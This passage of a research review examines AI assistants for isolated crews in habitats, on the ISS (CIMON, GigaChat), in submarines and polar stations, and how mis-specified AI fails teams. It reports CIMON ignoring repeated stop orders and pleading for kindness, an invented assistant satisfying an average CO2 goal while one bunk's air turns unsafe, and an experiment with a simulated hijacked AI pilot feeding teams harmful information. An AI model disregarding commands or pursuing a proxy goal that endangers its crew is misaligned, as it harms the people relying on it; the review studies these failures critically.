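The crew didn't bring their own problems to Harmony. The researchers wrote 15 situations, and each crew member put a question to Harmony about every one. They rated the answers from 0 to 5, could try again if dissatisfied, and stated their confidence in the result. Four of the situations show how mixed the ratings were:

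| Situation | Average quality | Satisfied at the first attempt | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making pancakes from dehydrated ingredients | 4.71 | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Treating a dislocated shoulder | 4.14 | 4 of 7 | 63% |
| Recognising and treating hypothermia | 4.21 | 3 of 7 | 62% |
| Purifying water after a technical fault | 1.86 | 2 of 7 | 69% |

Harmony was most convincing about pancakes and least convincing about water, although a crew in trouble would need good advice about water more. Participants gave the water answers the lowest quality score but reported more confidence in them than in the pancake recipe. Hilgers and colleagues also report that participants repeatedly expressed doubts about the water answers. People may have understood the confidence question in different ways, so the confidence ratings are weak evidence about calibration.

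A more basic limitation is that the crew awarded the quality scores. Someone who doesn't know how to treat a dislocated shoulder can judge whether the advice is clear and plausible but not whether it is right. A doctor's assessment of the same answers would have been more useful.

It is also impossible to tell what caused the changes in the ratings, because the setting became harsher, the crew became more tired and they had more practice with Harmony, all at the same time. The situations changed too, with a different five on each day of testing in the desert. People also took longer to formulate and record their questions as the mission went on. Hilgers and colleagues suggest that they were being more careful, but the questions grew from an average of 14 words on day 4 to about 24 on day 12, and longer questions take longer to say.

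A second group could have done the same four sessions at home, with the situations in random order. If their usefulness ratings had also fallen, the decline would more likely be due to the novelty of a chatbot wearing off than to the desert.

### A team spread over three worlds

HERA and the desert station put the whole crew in one place. On a real mission, some of the team would be in mission control and others might be on the Moon. *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions* (Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a testbed that simulates teams of astronauts, AI-enabled robots and ground controllers across Earth, the Moon and Mars. The researchers can change the communication conditions, disrupt work in progress and watch how the team adapts.

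They propose three kinds of measure for a team's resilience. Communication entropy describes how varied or predictable the team's communication is. One simple version looks at who sends the messages. If each member *i* sends a share *pᵢ* of them, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

When four members send equal shares of the messages, *H* is 2 bits. If mission control sends 85% and the other three send 5% each, *H* falls to about 0.85 bits. Neither value is good or bad in itself. A low value could mean that one person has taken charge of an emergency, or that the other three have stopped reporting what they see.

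Relaxation time measures how long a disturbed system takes to settle. Suppose a radio failure disrupts a team's usual pattern of communication, and the disruption fades exponentially with a relaxation time of ten minutes. About 37% of the disruption remains after ten minutes and 5% after 30. In the coolant leak described earlier, the crew's communication would have nearly returned to normal by the time they had to abandon the module.

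Influence measures quantify how strongly one team member's behaviour affects the others. They could show that a crew has begun to follow a robot's suggestions without discussion, or that nobody responds to the robot.

All three measures could run in the background without interrupting anyone, which would be useful on a long mission. The results so far are less informative. Zahmat Doost and colleagues find that resilient teams recover faster and coordinate more adaptively, but recovering quickly is a large part of what "resilient" means. A stronger test would be whether measures from one mission predict how well the same team handles a different emergency a week later.

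The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* attributes faster recovery in distributed space teams to adaptive coordination and better trust calibration. But communication entropy, relaxation time and influence don't measure trust directly. To support the claim about trust calibration, researchers would also have to record how reliable each robot was and how much its teammates relied on it.

### What a habitat adds and lacks

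Compared with a laboratory, a habitat mainly adds time. Over 45 days, people can learn where an assistant tends to be wrong, form habits and get bored with it, but they also get tired. Welsch (2026), who took part in a simulated mission called Asclepios VI, describes becoming much better at landing a virtual spacecraft on the Moon, but says that fatigue and the conditions of a longer mission can affect performance. Learning and fatigue can cancel out, so a crew whose fault-finding times stay level for six weeks may be undergoing both. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some crews the assistant in the first week and others in the fifth.

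Crew members also have to live with the consequences of what an assistant reports about them. An experiment that measured only how long each fault took to resolve would miss any effect of those reports on how the crew get along.

No habitat reproduces real danger. HERA's life-support faults are simulated, so the displayed carbon dioxide level can rise while the air stays fresh. A wrong repair wastes some of the crew's time and might embarrass them. By the earlier decision rule, a crew should check advice less often when mistakes have minor consequences. Crews might therefore check an assistant more carefully on a real spacecraft than in HERA, or fear might lead them to accept its first answer.

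Simulated missions also lack large samples. In HERA, a year-long campaign of four missions produced 16 participants. Researchers would need about 34 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (0.5 in the units used above) when comparing crews working together with and without an assistant. At four crews a year, this would take more than eight years, and any assistant they began testing in the first year would be long out of date by the last.

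## AI aboard real spacecraft, submarines and polar stations

Real crews have also worked with AI, but on smaller jobs than tracing a fault in the air supply. Most public information about these systems comes from the organisations that built or commissioned them, which prefer to announce successes. A few users have described their experience, but published measurements are rare.

### CIMON's 90 minutes

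CIMON is a plastic ball about the size of a medicine ball, with fans to move it and a cartoon face on a screen. Airbus built it for DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and IBM's Watson software handled its conversation. On 15 November 2018, the German astronaut Alexander Gerst unpacked it in the International Space Station's Columbus laboratory and worked with it for about 90 minutes.

At the start, people on the ground helped the astronaut Gerst try out his assistant, CIMON. According to Airbus' *Project CIMON* (2018), CIMON flew turns in every direction, found Gerst's face, showed him instructions for a school experiment on crystals, played a piece of music and a video about the Rubik's cube, and photographed and filmed him. The Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, whose control centre ran the session from Switzerland, says that CIMON first flew by remote control from Earth. A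 project manager there talked Gerst through the experiment.

They also supplied the connection it needed to hold a conversation. Gerst's words travelled by satellite to a control centre in Germany, then to Lucerne, then over the internet to an IBM data centre in Frankfurt, where Watson turned them into text and prepared a spoken reply. The satellite link took 0.4 seconds each way. A European Space Agency (ESA) spokesman said that answers came within a couple of seconds (Pultarova, 2018, *AI Robot CIMON Debuts at International Space Station*). With the same arrangement on a Mars mission, each answer would take about 44 minutes at the longest delays, and no answers would arrive during a communications blackout.

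The trouble began when Gerst asked for his favourite song, "The Man-Machine" by Kraftwerk. Johnson (2018), in *CIMON the European space robot cops an attitude in first test run*, reports that in the video CIMON acknowledged his orders to stop the music and start filming, but then invited him to sing along. When he repeated the order to stop, it promised more hits. It also kept floating back to one position in the cabin. While Gerst was explaining this to a colleague, CIMON asked him to "be nice, please", and then asked whether he didn't like it there. In Quartz's *There’s an AI robot sulking in the international space station*, Gerst protests that he is nice and that CIMON just hasn't seen him when he isn't. Gerst remarked that CIMON was "a little bit sensitive today", ended the test and called it a great demonstration.

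Most likely, the software kept treating whatever it heard as part of a conversation about music, including remarks that Gerst meant for someone else. CIMON's creators wanted it to show some personality, so its stock phrases made a misunderstanding sound like hurt feelings. In Klein and colleagues' 2004 terms, Gerst couldn't redirect his assistant by voice, and none of its replies helped him see why. "Music off, waiting for a command" would have been less charming but more useful. A plea for kindness is harmless during a demonstration, but it would waste the crew's time during a coolant leak.

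The official accounts were more positive than the video. Airbus announced that CIMON had passed its tests with flying colours, and the Lucerne project manager said that the voice communication had worked perfectly. ESA (2018) joked that CIMON liked the music so much that he didn't want to stop. The video is better evidence than these statements because it shows an astronaut giving the same order twice without success.

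Gerst had no more sessions with CIMON on that flight. The ball returned to Earth in August 2019 after 14 months on the station.

### CIMON-2 and stress

DLR sent up CIMON-2, an improved version, in December 2019, and the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano tried it out in February 2020. According to DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020), he told it to fly to a particular set of equipment in the Columbus module, and it found its way there. It also took pictures and videos on command and showed them to him. CIMON-2 had more sensitive microphones than its predecessor and could run for about 30% longer. On request, it could also analyse the emotion in what an astronaut said and adjust its replies to sound sympathetic.

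That function served one of the project's larger aims, to study whether an assistant can reduce stress on long missions. It might take over some of the work or, more ambitiously, ease the effects of isolation and of friction within the group. One session with one astronaut couldn't test either idea. Researchers would have to compare the stress and workload of several astronauts over weeks with the assistant and weeks without it. The assistant might lower stress by saving astronauts trips to the laptop, or raise it if they have to repeat every order.

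DLR said that the team had completed an initial analysis and was delighted with CIMON-2's performance, but neither its announcement nor Airbus's announcement about the first CIMON gives figures for stress, workload or time saved. Yamaguchi, Mora Vargas and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of CIMON and the station's other free-flying robots, NASA's Astrobee and Japan's Int-Ball. They work for the space agencies and Airbus, so their paper is not an independent evaluation.

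CIMON was still flying in 2025. In a demonstration called ICHIBAN, the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi gave it spoken commands for Int-Ball2, a robotic camera in another module, and used the camera's pictures to search for hidden items. IBM says astronauts spend about a tenth of their working time taking photographs, so a camera that obeys spoken commands could save them several hours a week. But IBM's listed objectives are to make the robots communicate across separate networks and to interest the public, and do not include measuring the time saved.

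### Eight months with GigaChat

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, has tested a language model with its crew for much longer. GigaChat, which the Russian bank Sberbank developed, travelled to the station with the cosmonaut Sergei Kud-Sverchkov in November 2025. It runs without servers on the ground, so a model like it could keep working through a communications blackout.

In April 2026, Kud-Sverchkov told the news agency TASS that the system was writing up conversations with the ground, preparing messages to Earth and drafting reports. He explained in ABC Color's *La EEI utiliza por primera vez tecnologías de inteligencia artificial autónoma* (2026) that it recognises speech and turns it into notes or a short summary in the required format. He called this the first use of a language model aboard the station. CIMON had brought AI there in 2018, but its language software stayed in Frankfurt.

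The April reports described a system designed for a noisy cabin, many abbreviations, and speech that mixes Russian and English. Kud-Sverchkov landed on 26 July and told a press conference two days later that the software was still under test and could not yet help the crew as much as they would like. According to Sputnik's *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026), he said that its developers still had to adapt it to the noise, the specialist terms and the mixture of languages. The developers may have prepared for these conditions on Earth and found the station harder than they expected, which is a good argument for testing such systems in orbit.

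The cosmonaut's judgement is stronger evidence than the announcements, because he had lived with the system for eight months and had no obvious reason to disparage his own agency's project. But it is still one man's opinion, and he gave no error rate.

Noise alone is a serious obstacle to speech recognition on the ISS. Воробьева (2026), in *Российский космонавт рассказал о сложностях обучения ИИ для работы на МКС*, puts the constant background noise at about 60 decibels. Ordinary speech is roughly that loud from a metre away, so a microphone at that distance picks up the voice and the station's machinery about equally. A headset microphone 10 cm from the mouth would raise the voice by about 20 decibels, but it wouldn't help with the vocabulary or with English names in Russian sentences. Daphne-AT also struggled to recognise speech in HERA, even though it only had to handle English.

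Even a small error rate can cancel the benefit of automatic drafts. Suppose a cosmonaut needs 20 minutes to write a 500-word report, but only four to read a draft, plus one minute to find and correct each mistake. The draft saves time only if it contains fewer than 16 mistakes. A system that gets 97% of words right makes about 15, which saves him about a minute. Some mistakes also matter more than others. If the software drops the "not" from "the valve is not closed" and he misses it, mission control receives a false report in his name.

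iXBT's *ИИ уже работает на МКС* reports that Sergei Krikalev, the Roscosmos deputy head who runs its crewed programmes, described the report writing in July as part of an experimental programme. Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026) reports that Dmitry Gorshkov, another deputy head, said in November that cosmonauts would use GigaChat for a wider range of tasks. The developers may have solved the speech problems since July, or Roscosmos may simply want to try more uses. Roscosmos could clarify this by publishing how many corrections the crew had to make per report before and after any changes to the software. Reports are a sensible first use because a person can check them before they are sent. If the software still mishears the names of parts, diagnosing faults would be a poor next step.

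### A medical assistant and a robot to fetch the bag

NASA and Google's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) is a proof of concept meant to help the crew member responsible for medical care diagnose patients when no doctor on Earth can answer in time. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), written by a Google vice president, reports that early results "showed promise" but gives no scores.

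*Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides on NASA's server, describes giving an AI tool the kind of exam in which medical students work through a staged case while examiners mark them. The tool used Llama 3.1, a Meta language model that newer models have long since overtaken. It had to take a history, go through a physical examination, list possible diagnoses and propose a plan of care. Three doctors, one of them an astronaut, gave it 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. The slides don't use the name CMO-DA, but Jacobs attributes the same three scores to it in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*.

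Jacobs calls the scores "diagnostic accuracy", which is misleading because each one is a mark for a whole consultation. There was only one case for each complaint, so the 88% for ankle injury is not the share of ankle injuries the tool identified correctly. A tool could get most of the marks for polite, thorough questions and still choose the wrong treatment.

Nelson and colleagues also report strong agreement between the examiners, with correlations from 0.74 to above 0.99. These correlations show that the examiners' marks rose and fell together, but they don't confirm the level of the scores, because they would be just as high if one examiner had marked the tool 20 points lower throughout.

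The exam did not include medical officers, the people the tool is supposed to help. Before relying on the tool, NASA would need to compare medical officers who have it with equally trained officers who have only a handbook. That comparison is necessary because an assistant may not improve a crew's performance. HERA crews, for example, did not resolve faults significantly faster with Daphne-AT. The test cases should also include illnesses particular to spaceflight, which NASA plans to add in later versions.

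One lesson on the slides is "Prompt is EVERYthing". The prompt is the set of written instructions that tell the model how to behave. If changing a few lines can make the tool noticeably better or worse, NASA should repeat the exam after every edit, including any it transmits to a crew already on the way to Mars. Where the model runs also matters. Jacobs describes a version on Google's cloud, which would have the same problem with distance as CIMON. Red Hat, a software company, says researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center are testing CMO-DA with the company's own tool for running models locally.

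The two organisations are also working on a robot for deep-space missions. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026) describes how it would mostly move cargo, organise tools and secure compartments, but could also help take vital signs or perform simple ultrasound scans. In an example from TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*, an astronaut has severe back pain that might come from kidney stones. The robot fetches and prepares the ultrasound equipment, and the medical officer interprets the images and decides what to do. This clear division of authority leaves the judgement to a person in a case much like flank pain, on which the medical tool scored lowest.

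According to Kelly, the robot has so far found and moved a medical bag in a laboratory with a success rate of 85%. TechRadar doesn't report the number of attempts, so the figure is hard to judge. If the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. If a scan required three separate items and the robot fetched each with 85% reliability, it would bring all three only about 61% of the time. A missing item hardly matters if somebody else can get it, but it could matter a great deal if the only other person nearby is holding the patient still. NASA declined to give TechRadar details of the project.

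### Five prizes in the submarine force

In 2026, the US Navy's Atlantic submarine force held a competition called Project Silent Edge, in which sailors used generative AI to build tools for their own work, and announced five winners (Submarine Force Atlantic, 2026). The last column of the table gives a plausible consequence of an error. The consequences in that column are not from the announcement.

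| Winner's post | What the tool does | If it makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *Oklahoma*, an attack submarine not yet in commission | Checks the reactor plant's maintenance schedule against its current condition | The crew plan work that the plant isn't ready for |
| *West Virginia*, a ballistic-missile submarine | Forecasts noise in a region from naval weather messages | The crew misjudge how far sonar can hear |
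| *Oklahoma* | Sorts and routes checklists for technical changes | A change reaches the wrong reviewer |
| A training centre in Georgia | Audits instructors' qualifications | An unqualified instructor passes |
| A submarine group's staff ashore | Looks for financial risks in a unit report | Somebody learns of a money problem too late |

These are mostly clerical jobs, unlike those of the AI crewmate in the theoretical papers. This may be a strength, because the sailors who built the tools know the work and are well placed to spot an absurd answer, and most of the output is easy to check against its source documents. The noise forecast would be especially easy to test, because the sonar technician who wrote it could compare each forecast with the noise the boat's sensors recorded.

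The announcement doesn't mention any such test. Its most specific claim is that the audit tool cut a review from several hours to minutes and improved accuracy, but it doesn't give error rates from before or after. It also doesn't report any use of the tools on patrol, and two of the three winners who serve on submarines belong to a boat that hasn't joined the fleet. If the tools depend on a generative AI service ashore, a submerged crew couldn't count on reaching it.

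The reactor tool needs the most care. If it finds real scheduling conflicts for months, the officers who used to look for them may stop looking, so random checks by hand would be worthwhile here too. The navy has promised further guidance on AI for its Atlantic and Pacific submarine forces, which would be a suitable place to require these checks.

### What submariners told a defence company

An older British study offers a wider range of opinion than prize-winners, who are enthusiasts. For *Trust in Automation: how this is shaped by the human operator and the underwater domain*, Field (2019) interviewed seven civilians and 20 members of the armed forces, nine of them submariners. The service members had between 7 and 36 years' experience.

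Many of the military personnel felt that automation restricted their independence, especially when it took over tasks that had belonged to human teammates. The submariners said this more clearly and confidently than the soldiers and air force personnel. The pilots whom Tokadlı and Dorneich interviewed, by contrast, were willing to hand an AI as many tasks as possible. Submariners can decide very little for themselves during their months at sea, so they may value the decisions they have left. They may also just be used to depending on particular shipmates.

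Participants disagreed about whether military life makes people readier to accept new technology. Some thought it did, because service personnel learn to base trust on who holds command responsibility, so a sailor can trust a machine because the captain answers for it. Others thought that bad experiences and resentment at having so little control made people less willing to adapt. A navy might therefore gain acceptance for an AI by naming the officer responsible for it and leaving operators some real choice about when to use it.

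Field also found more mistrust of technology that blurs the line between person and machine. A satellite navigation system that speaks its directions blurs that line more than one that shows them on a screen. This counts against giving a control-room AI a face or a chatty voice, at least until submariners have tried one.

The study comes from BAE Systems, a defence company with a commercial interest in getting military personnel to accept automation. That interest may have shaped how the paper explains reluctance, which it attributes partly to "unconscious bias". Submariners might instead be reluctant because they have seen sensors fail at a bad moment. However, the paper also reports objections that don't serve the company's commercial interest. It summarises what people said without quoting them, so readers can't judge the interpretation. Field acknowledges that such a study can't produce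 statistical conclusions. The study is best used as a source of questions for a larger survey, ideally run by researchers who don't supply the navy.

### Polar stations

Two studies from 2026 cover relations between people in polar crews, but neither shows whether wintering crews use AI. Concordia has a limited internet connection in winter, so its crew could in principle consult an ordinary chatbot, which a Mars crew could not do. A polar station would therefore be a convenient place to study an AI assistant under real isolation, with a new crew every year.

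*Investigating the Effects of Trust in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme Teams* (Käosaar, Rivera and Marques-Quinteiro, 2026) combines qualitative material from Antarctic field missions with a survey of people who had worked in ICE environments. The researchers conclude that trust has a thinking part and a feeling part, and that it is influenced by ability, benevolence, integrity and identification, which roughly means seeing the other person as one of us. They also found that psychological safety, the feeling that you can admit a mistake or ask for help without suffering for it, links trust to how safe people feel, how well the team holds together and how well its members are doing.

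The survey probably recruited participants through a 2023 call from ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. The call sought people who had spent at least two weeks in a polar region since June 2021, and asked them to complete two ten-minute questionnaires a week apart. If so, some respondents were recalling short trips afterwards. They may know a good deal about how trust forms but less about how it lasts through a winter.

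How far each component applies to an AI is a matter of argument, because the study did not test one:

- Ability carries over directly. A crew can count how many of an assistant's diagnoses were right.
- Integrity carries over in part. An AI can't be honest out of principle, but the crew can check whether it follows its stated rules, for example by keeping a private medical conversation private.
- Benevolence belongs mainly to the people behind the machine. A wintering doctor who trusts an assistant's good intentions is trusting the agency that decides what it records.
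- Identification is the weakest fit. The assistant won't freeze if the generator fails, however often it says "we".

The first three correspond closely to performance, process and purpose, Lee and See's bases of trust in automation. Identification has no counterpart in their list, and it is the one a friendly voice is most likely to produce without justification. CIMON appealed to that feeling when it asked Gerst whether he liked it there.

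Psychological safety belongs to the whole crew, and an AI could easily damage it. Software like GigaChat turns speech into notes for Earth. If a station used such software to summarise calls to headquarters, a mechanic might stop mentioning small mistakes once he realised they were going into a permanent record. Letting the crew read and edit each summary before it leaves the station would remove much of the risk.

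The other study, by Cantisani and colleagues, tracked a winter crew at Concordia with proximity sensors. The university's press release, idw's *Too Much Proximity May Affect Team Well-Being* (2026), reports that the sensors worked reliably in extreme conditions without getting in the crew's way much, and suggests that the findings may also apply to submarines. That is a guess, because the study covered one crew of a dozen people and submarines carry ten times as many. The researchers want to spot social problems early so that teams can get support, and an AI could plausibly spot them. Its designers would have to be careful about what it advised, because the people at Concordia who spent more time near others tended to report more conflict. Someone who eats alone for a week may seem to need company but may be sensibly avoiding an argument.

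## How teams fail when the AI is mis-specified

Gerst knew at once that something was wrong when CIMON offered more music instead of stopping, but an AI can also fail a crew without behaving oddly. An AI is broken if it doesn't do what its designers built it to do, and mis-specified if it works as built but its designers gave it the wrong goal, role, limits or information about its team. For example, a life-support assistant has a broken part if its carbon dioxide sensor sticks at a low reading. The same assistant is mis-specified if its designers set it to monitor the wrong measurement, even if every sensor works.

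The usual remedies for broken equipment don't help with a mis-specified AI. It passes its self-tests, and restarting it restores the same mistake. A second copy of the software gives the same answer, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the answer is right. Somebody has to realise that the instructions are wrong, and the people who wrote them may be twenty light-minutes away.

### Wrong goal: a safe average and an unsafe bunk

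In an invented example, the agency instructs the assistant to keep the average carbon dioxide level in the cabin at or below 3 units. The ship has four compartments of equal size. One night their levels are 2, 2, 2 and 5, and someone is asleep in the compartment at 5. No alarm sounds because the average is 2.75.

Because the alarm depends on the average across four compartments, improving the air in three of them means the fourth can get worse without an alarm. If the other three all read *a*, the fourth can reach 12 − 3*a* before the average passes 3. That is 6 units when the others are at 2, and 9 units when they are at 1.

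A crew member wakes with a headache and asks the assistant whether the air is all right. It replies, correctly, that the cabin average is within limits. If she trusts it completely, she takes a painkiller and assumes the bunk caused the headache. If she has some doubts, she checks the air beside her pillow with a handheld sensor the next night. She has the best chance of noticing the problem, but it also impairs her judgement.

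A rough calculation shows how much trust can delay the discovery. If the engineer checks one compartment at random during the night, she has a one-in-four chance of finding the bad air, so she needs four checks on average. That takes about four nights if she checks every night, but about four weeks if she trusts the assistant enough to check only once a week. If she checks only by day, when the bunk is empty and its compartment also reads 2, she will never find the problem, and each check will give her another reason to trust the assistant.

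Quiet nights have the same effect. In the beta model described earlier, 50 apparent successes raise the estimated reliability to about 98%, even if the assistant missed the problem on all 50 nights.

More accurate sensors wouldn't help, because their readings are already correct. A stricter limit on the average would help only sometimes, as the table shows.

| Goal | Readings of 2, 2, 2 and 5 | Readings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 |
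|---|---|---|
| Average at or below 3 | 2.75, no alarm | 2, no alarm |
| Average at or below 2.5 | 2.75, alarm | 2, no alarm |
| Every compartment at or below 3 | 5, alarm | 5, alarm |

The solution is to set the limit for every compartment. This will cause more alarms, for instance when two people exercise in the same module, so doctors would have to decide how long a peak may last before the alarm sounds.

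Several people could have caught the error. Before launch, a tester could have tried uneven readings, or a doctor could have asked whether the average matched the air anyone was breathing. During the flight, mission control could have noticed only if the ship sent all four readings, not just the average.

### Wrong role, wrong limits, wrong team

The other three errors can arise on the same ship, again in invented cases.

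Suppose the assistant may recommend starting the backup scrubber but may not start it, and the crew trained with an earlier version that did start it. When the main scrubber weakens, the assistant displays "backup scrubber advised". The doctor on watch assumes that the backup is already running, and the air gets worse for hours. The danger comes from the mismatch between what the crew expects the assistant to do and what it is allowed to do, since either version of the role could have been safe. A trainer could have found the mismatch by comparing the simulator with the ship's software, and the doctor would probably have noticed it if the screen had displayed "backup off, waiting for you".

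An error in specifying the limits of the assistant's competence takes longer to cause harm. Suppose the assistant sorts every fault into one of 40 known types and cannot report that none of them fits. Mould starts to grow in an air duct. The closest match is a clogged filter, so the assistant recommends a new filter. While fitting it, the engineer knocks some of the mould loose and the airflow improves, so she records the diagnosis as correct. A week later the assistant makes the same recommendation. By the third week she has used up spare filters that nobody can replace.

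She is well placed to notice the error, because a repair that has to be repeated every week was probably the wrong repair. But if she trusted the assistant highly, she would suspect a bad batch of filters first. Testers could have found the error before launch by leaving some faults off the assistant's list and seeing what it did with them. The designers would have to add an answer for "no known fault fits" to fix it, and the crew could agree to open the duct whenever the same diagnosis came up twice in a month.

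The last error is about who does which job. The assistant sends air alerts to the engineer because its files list her as responsible. She has had a fever for two days and the doctor has taken over her work, but nobody has updated the files. At three in the morning the assistant sends an alert to the engineer's tablet, gets no reply and sends it again. Everyone aboard knows she is ill, so anyone could have corrected the files, but each of them may have assumed that someone else had. A daily update would help if people remembered it. Having the assistant wake the whole crew when nobody answers within two minutes would be safer, since that works even when its files are out of date.

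### A pilot that fails on purpose

Nobody has published an experiment that gives an isolated crew a mis-specified AI to see who notices. The closest evidence comes from the drone simulation described earlier, in which a navigator and a photographer work with an artificial pilot. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) deliberately made the pilot and its equipment fail.

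They recruited 44 people, mostly in their twenties, to form 22 teams of two. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot with a restricted vocabulary, and the participants believed it was autonomous. Each team spent two seven-hour sessions in the laboratory, one or two weeks apart, and flew ten missions of 40 minutes. The researchers introduced three kinds of failure:

- Automation failure: a display stopped working properly for one member of the team.
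- Autonomy failure: the pilot gave its teammates wrong information or did the wrong thing, such as flying on before the photographer had taken a picture.
- Malicious takeover: an attacker supposedly hijacked the pilot, which then gave the team harmful information.

The first two happened once per mission from the second mission on, and the takeover happened only in the last. Teams had about 400 seconds to recover and take a good photograph of the target.

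Only the display failure is clearly an equipment fault. A pilot that keeps flying and sending messages while pursuing the wrong target looks much like a mis-specified one to its teammates. After the takeover, the pilot was pursuing someone else's goal.

Teams coped better with the displays than with the pilot. Over the ten missions they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's, and they did poorly against the takeover. The five best teams overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission and the seven weakest about 1.1, when most missions contained two. (The researchers had grouped the teams partly by how they handled failures, so some gap was inevitable.)

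All three members had to share the missing information to recover from a failed display. When the AI pilot itself failed, the navigator and photographer had to keep sending it the right information until it corrected itself. One weak team handled the display failure in its last mission but neither of the other two failures. The navigator sent nothing while the pilot was behaving abnormally, and during the takeover the photographer either didn't realise what was happening or didn't anticipate what the others needed.

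Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, suggest three reasons why the AI pilot's failures were harder to handle than display failures. Failed displays were more obvious, the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise, and people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. They didn't test these explanations. An experimenter could pause the mission during a failure and privately ask both people whether anything was wrong. A crew that had noticed but stayed silent would need practice in speaking up, while one that hadn't noticed would need better displays.

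Persistent correction is also of limited use in the carbon dioxide example. The navigator could correct the pilot because she had the flight plan in front of her and the pilot could accept the correction. The sleeper has nothing to check the assistant against unless she fetches a sensor. Even if she told the assistant ten times that her air was bad, it would keep managing the average carbon dioxide level.

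Trust in the pilot fell between the first session and the second. Teams with moderate trust tended to recover from more of the pilot's failures than teams with very high or very low trust, although trust explained only about 12% of the variation. This fits the idea that a crew should trust an assistant enough to work with it but still monitor it. The evidence is weak, though, because the analysis treated 84 sets of answers as independent when they came from 44 people in 22 teams. Participants also answered after the failures, so how well they recovered may have affected their trust.

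Demir and colleagues measured how closely team members' messages were linked over time. Teams with stronger links trusted the AI pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures, so lively conversation with an AI is a poor sign that the crew would catch its mistakes.

Researchers also need a way to tell a team that has recovered from one that hasn't noticed the failure. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two experiments with the artificial pilot. One of their scores subtracts a team's efficiency on the target where the failure occurs from its efficiency on the next target, both out of 1,000. A team that drops to 500 and then returns to 900 scores 400. A score of 20 could mean that the failure hardly affected the team, as when it gets 880 and then 900, or that the team never recovered, as when it gets 400 and then 420.

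Grimm and colleagues point out this ambiguity themselves. When the AI is mis-specified, the third team is the main concern, because its results look steady while the error continues. Anyone using such a score on a mission would have to check the level of performance as well as how much it changes.

Their second experiment made the failures more complex and trained some teams in coordination and others in trust calibration. They expected the two kinds of training to help with different failures, and the effects did differ, so training a crew to handle a failed display may not prepare it for an AI teammate that gives misleading information.

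In both experiments, participants soon had good reason to expect trouble. A crew whose assistant has worked well for eight months would have much less reason to distrust it, and would probably react more slowly than teams that met two failures in almost every mission.

### Cadets and bad advice

Military training might make people better at rejecting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

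Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. They also learned whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

The researchers measured automation bias, which here means switching to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, and algorithm aversion, or rejecting the AI's correct advice. They used only the easier trials, in which people could check the answer themselves.

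| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimates control for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and opinions about it.

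The last row is probably weak evidence about aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of trials is about twice what that would produce and matches the number of easier trials with any AI advice. If the analysis used all of those easier trials, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The advice was right about half the time and people seldom changed their answers, so a figure near 45% would appear in both groups even if nobody distrusted the AI.

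The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was still under test (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it does not protect against a mis-specified assistant, which will have passed its tests. The tests for the carbon dioxide system, for example, would have confirmed that it kept the average below 3.

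Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice compared with 52% for the public.

Following bad advice is an error of commission, while doing nothing because the automation gave no warning is an error of omission. This experiment could not measure errors of omission, so a crew could do everything the cadets did well and still miss a silent failure, as when no alarm sounded for the sleeper breathing bad air. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of automation bias with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Similarly, in the submarine simulations, people often missed a late mistake by automation that had worked perfectly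 until then.

### Three accidents with older automation

In the following accidents, automation and people acted on different assumptions about the same situation. All involved real equipment, and one caused deaths. None involved a modern AI, and only the first affected an inhabited spacecraft.

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station, which had seven people aboard. About three hours later, its thrusters fired and turned the whole station. Controllers countered with thrusters on other Russian parts of the station and regained control in under an hour. NASA first said the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but its flight director later put the rotation at about 540 degrees. NASA said the crew had not been in danger.

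Roscosmos said that a brief software failure had made the module carry out a command to fire its engines and pull away. This sounds more like a broken system than a mis-specified one, though its statement is too short to settle the matter. The limited lesson is that a new component can disturb everything attached to it, so its authority to act should change when it becomes part of a larger craft. Had this happened near Mars, the ground controllers who helped stop the rotation would not have known about it until many minutes after it began.

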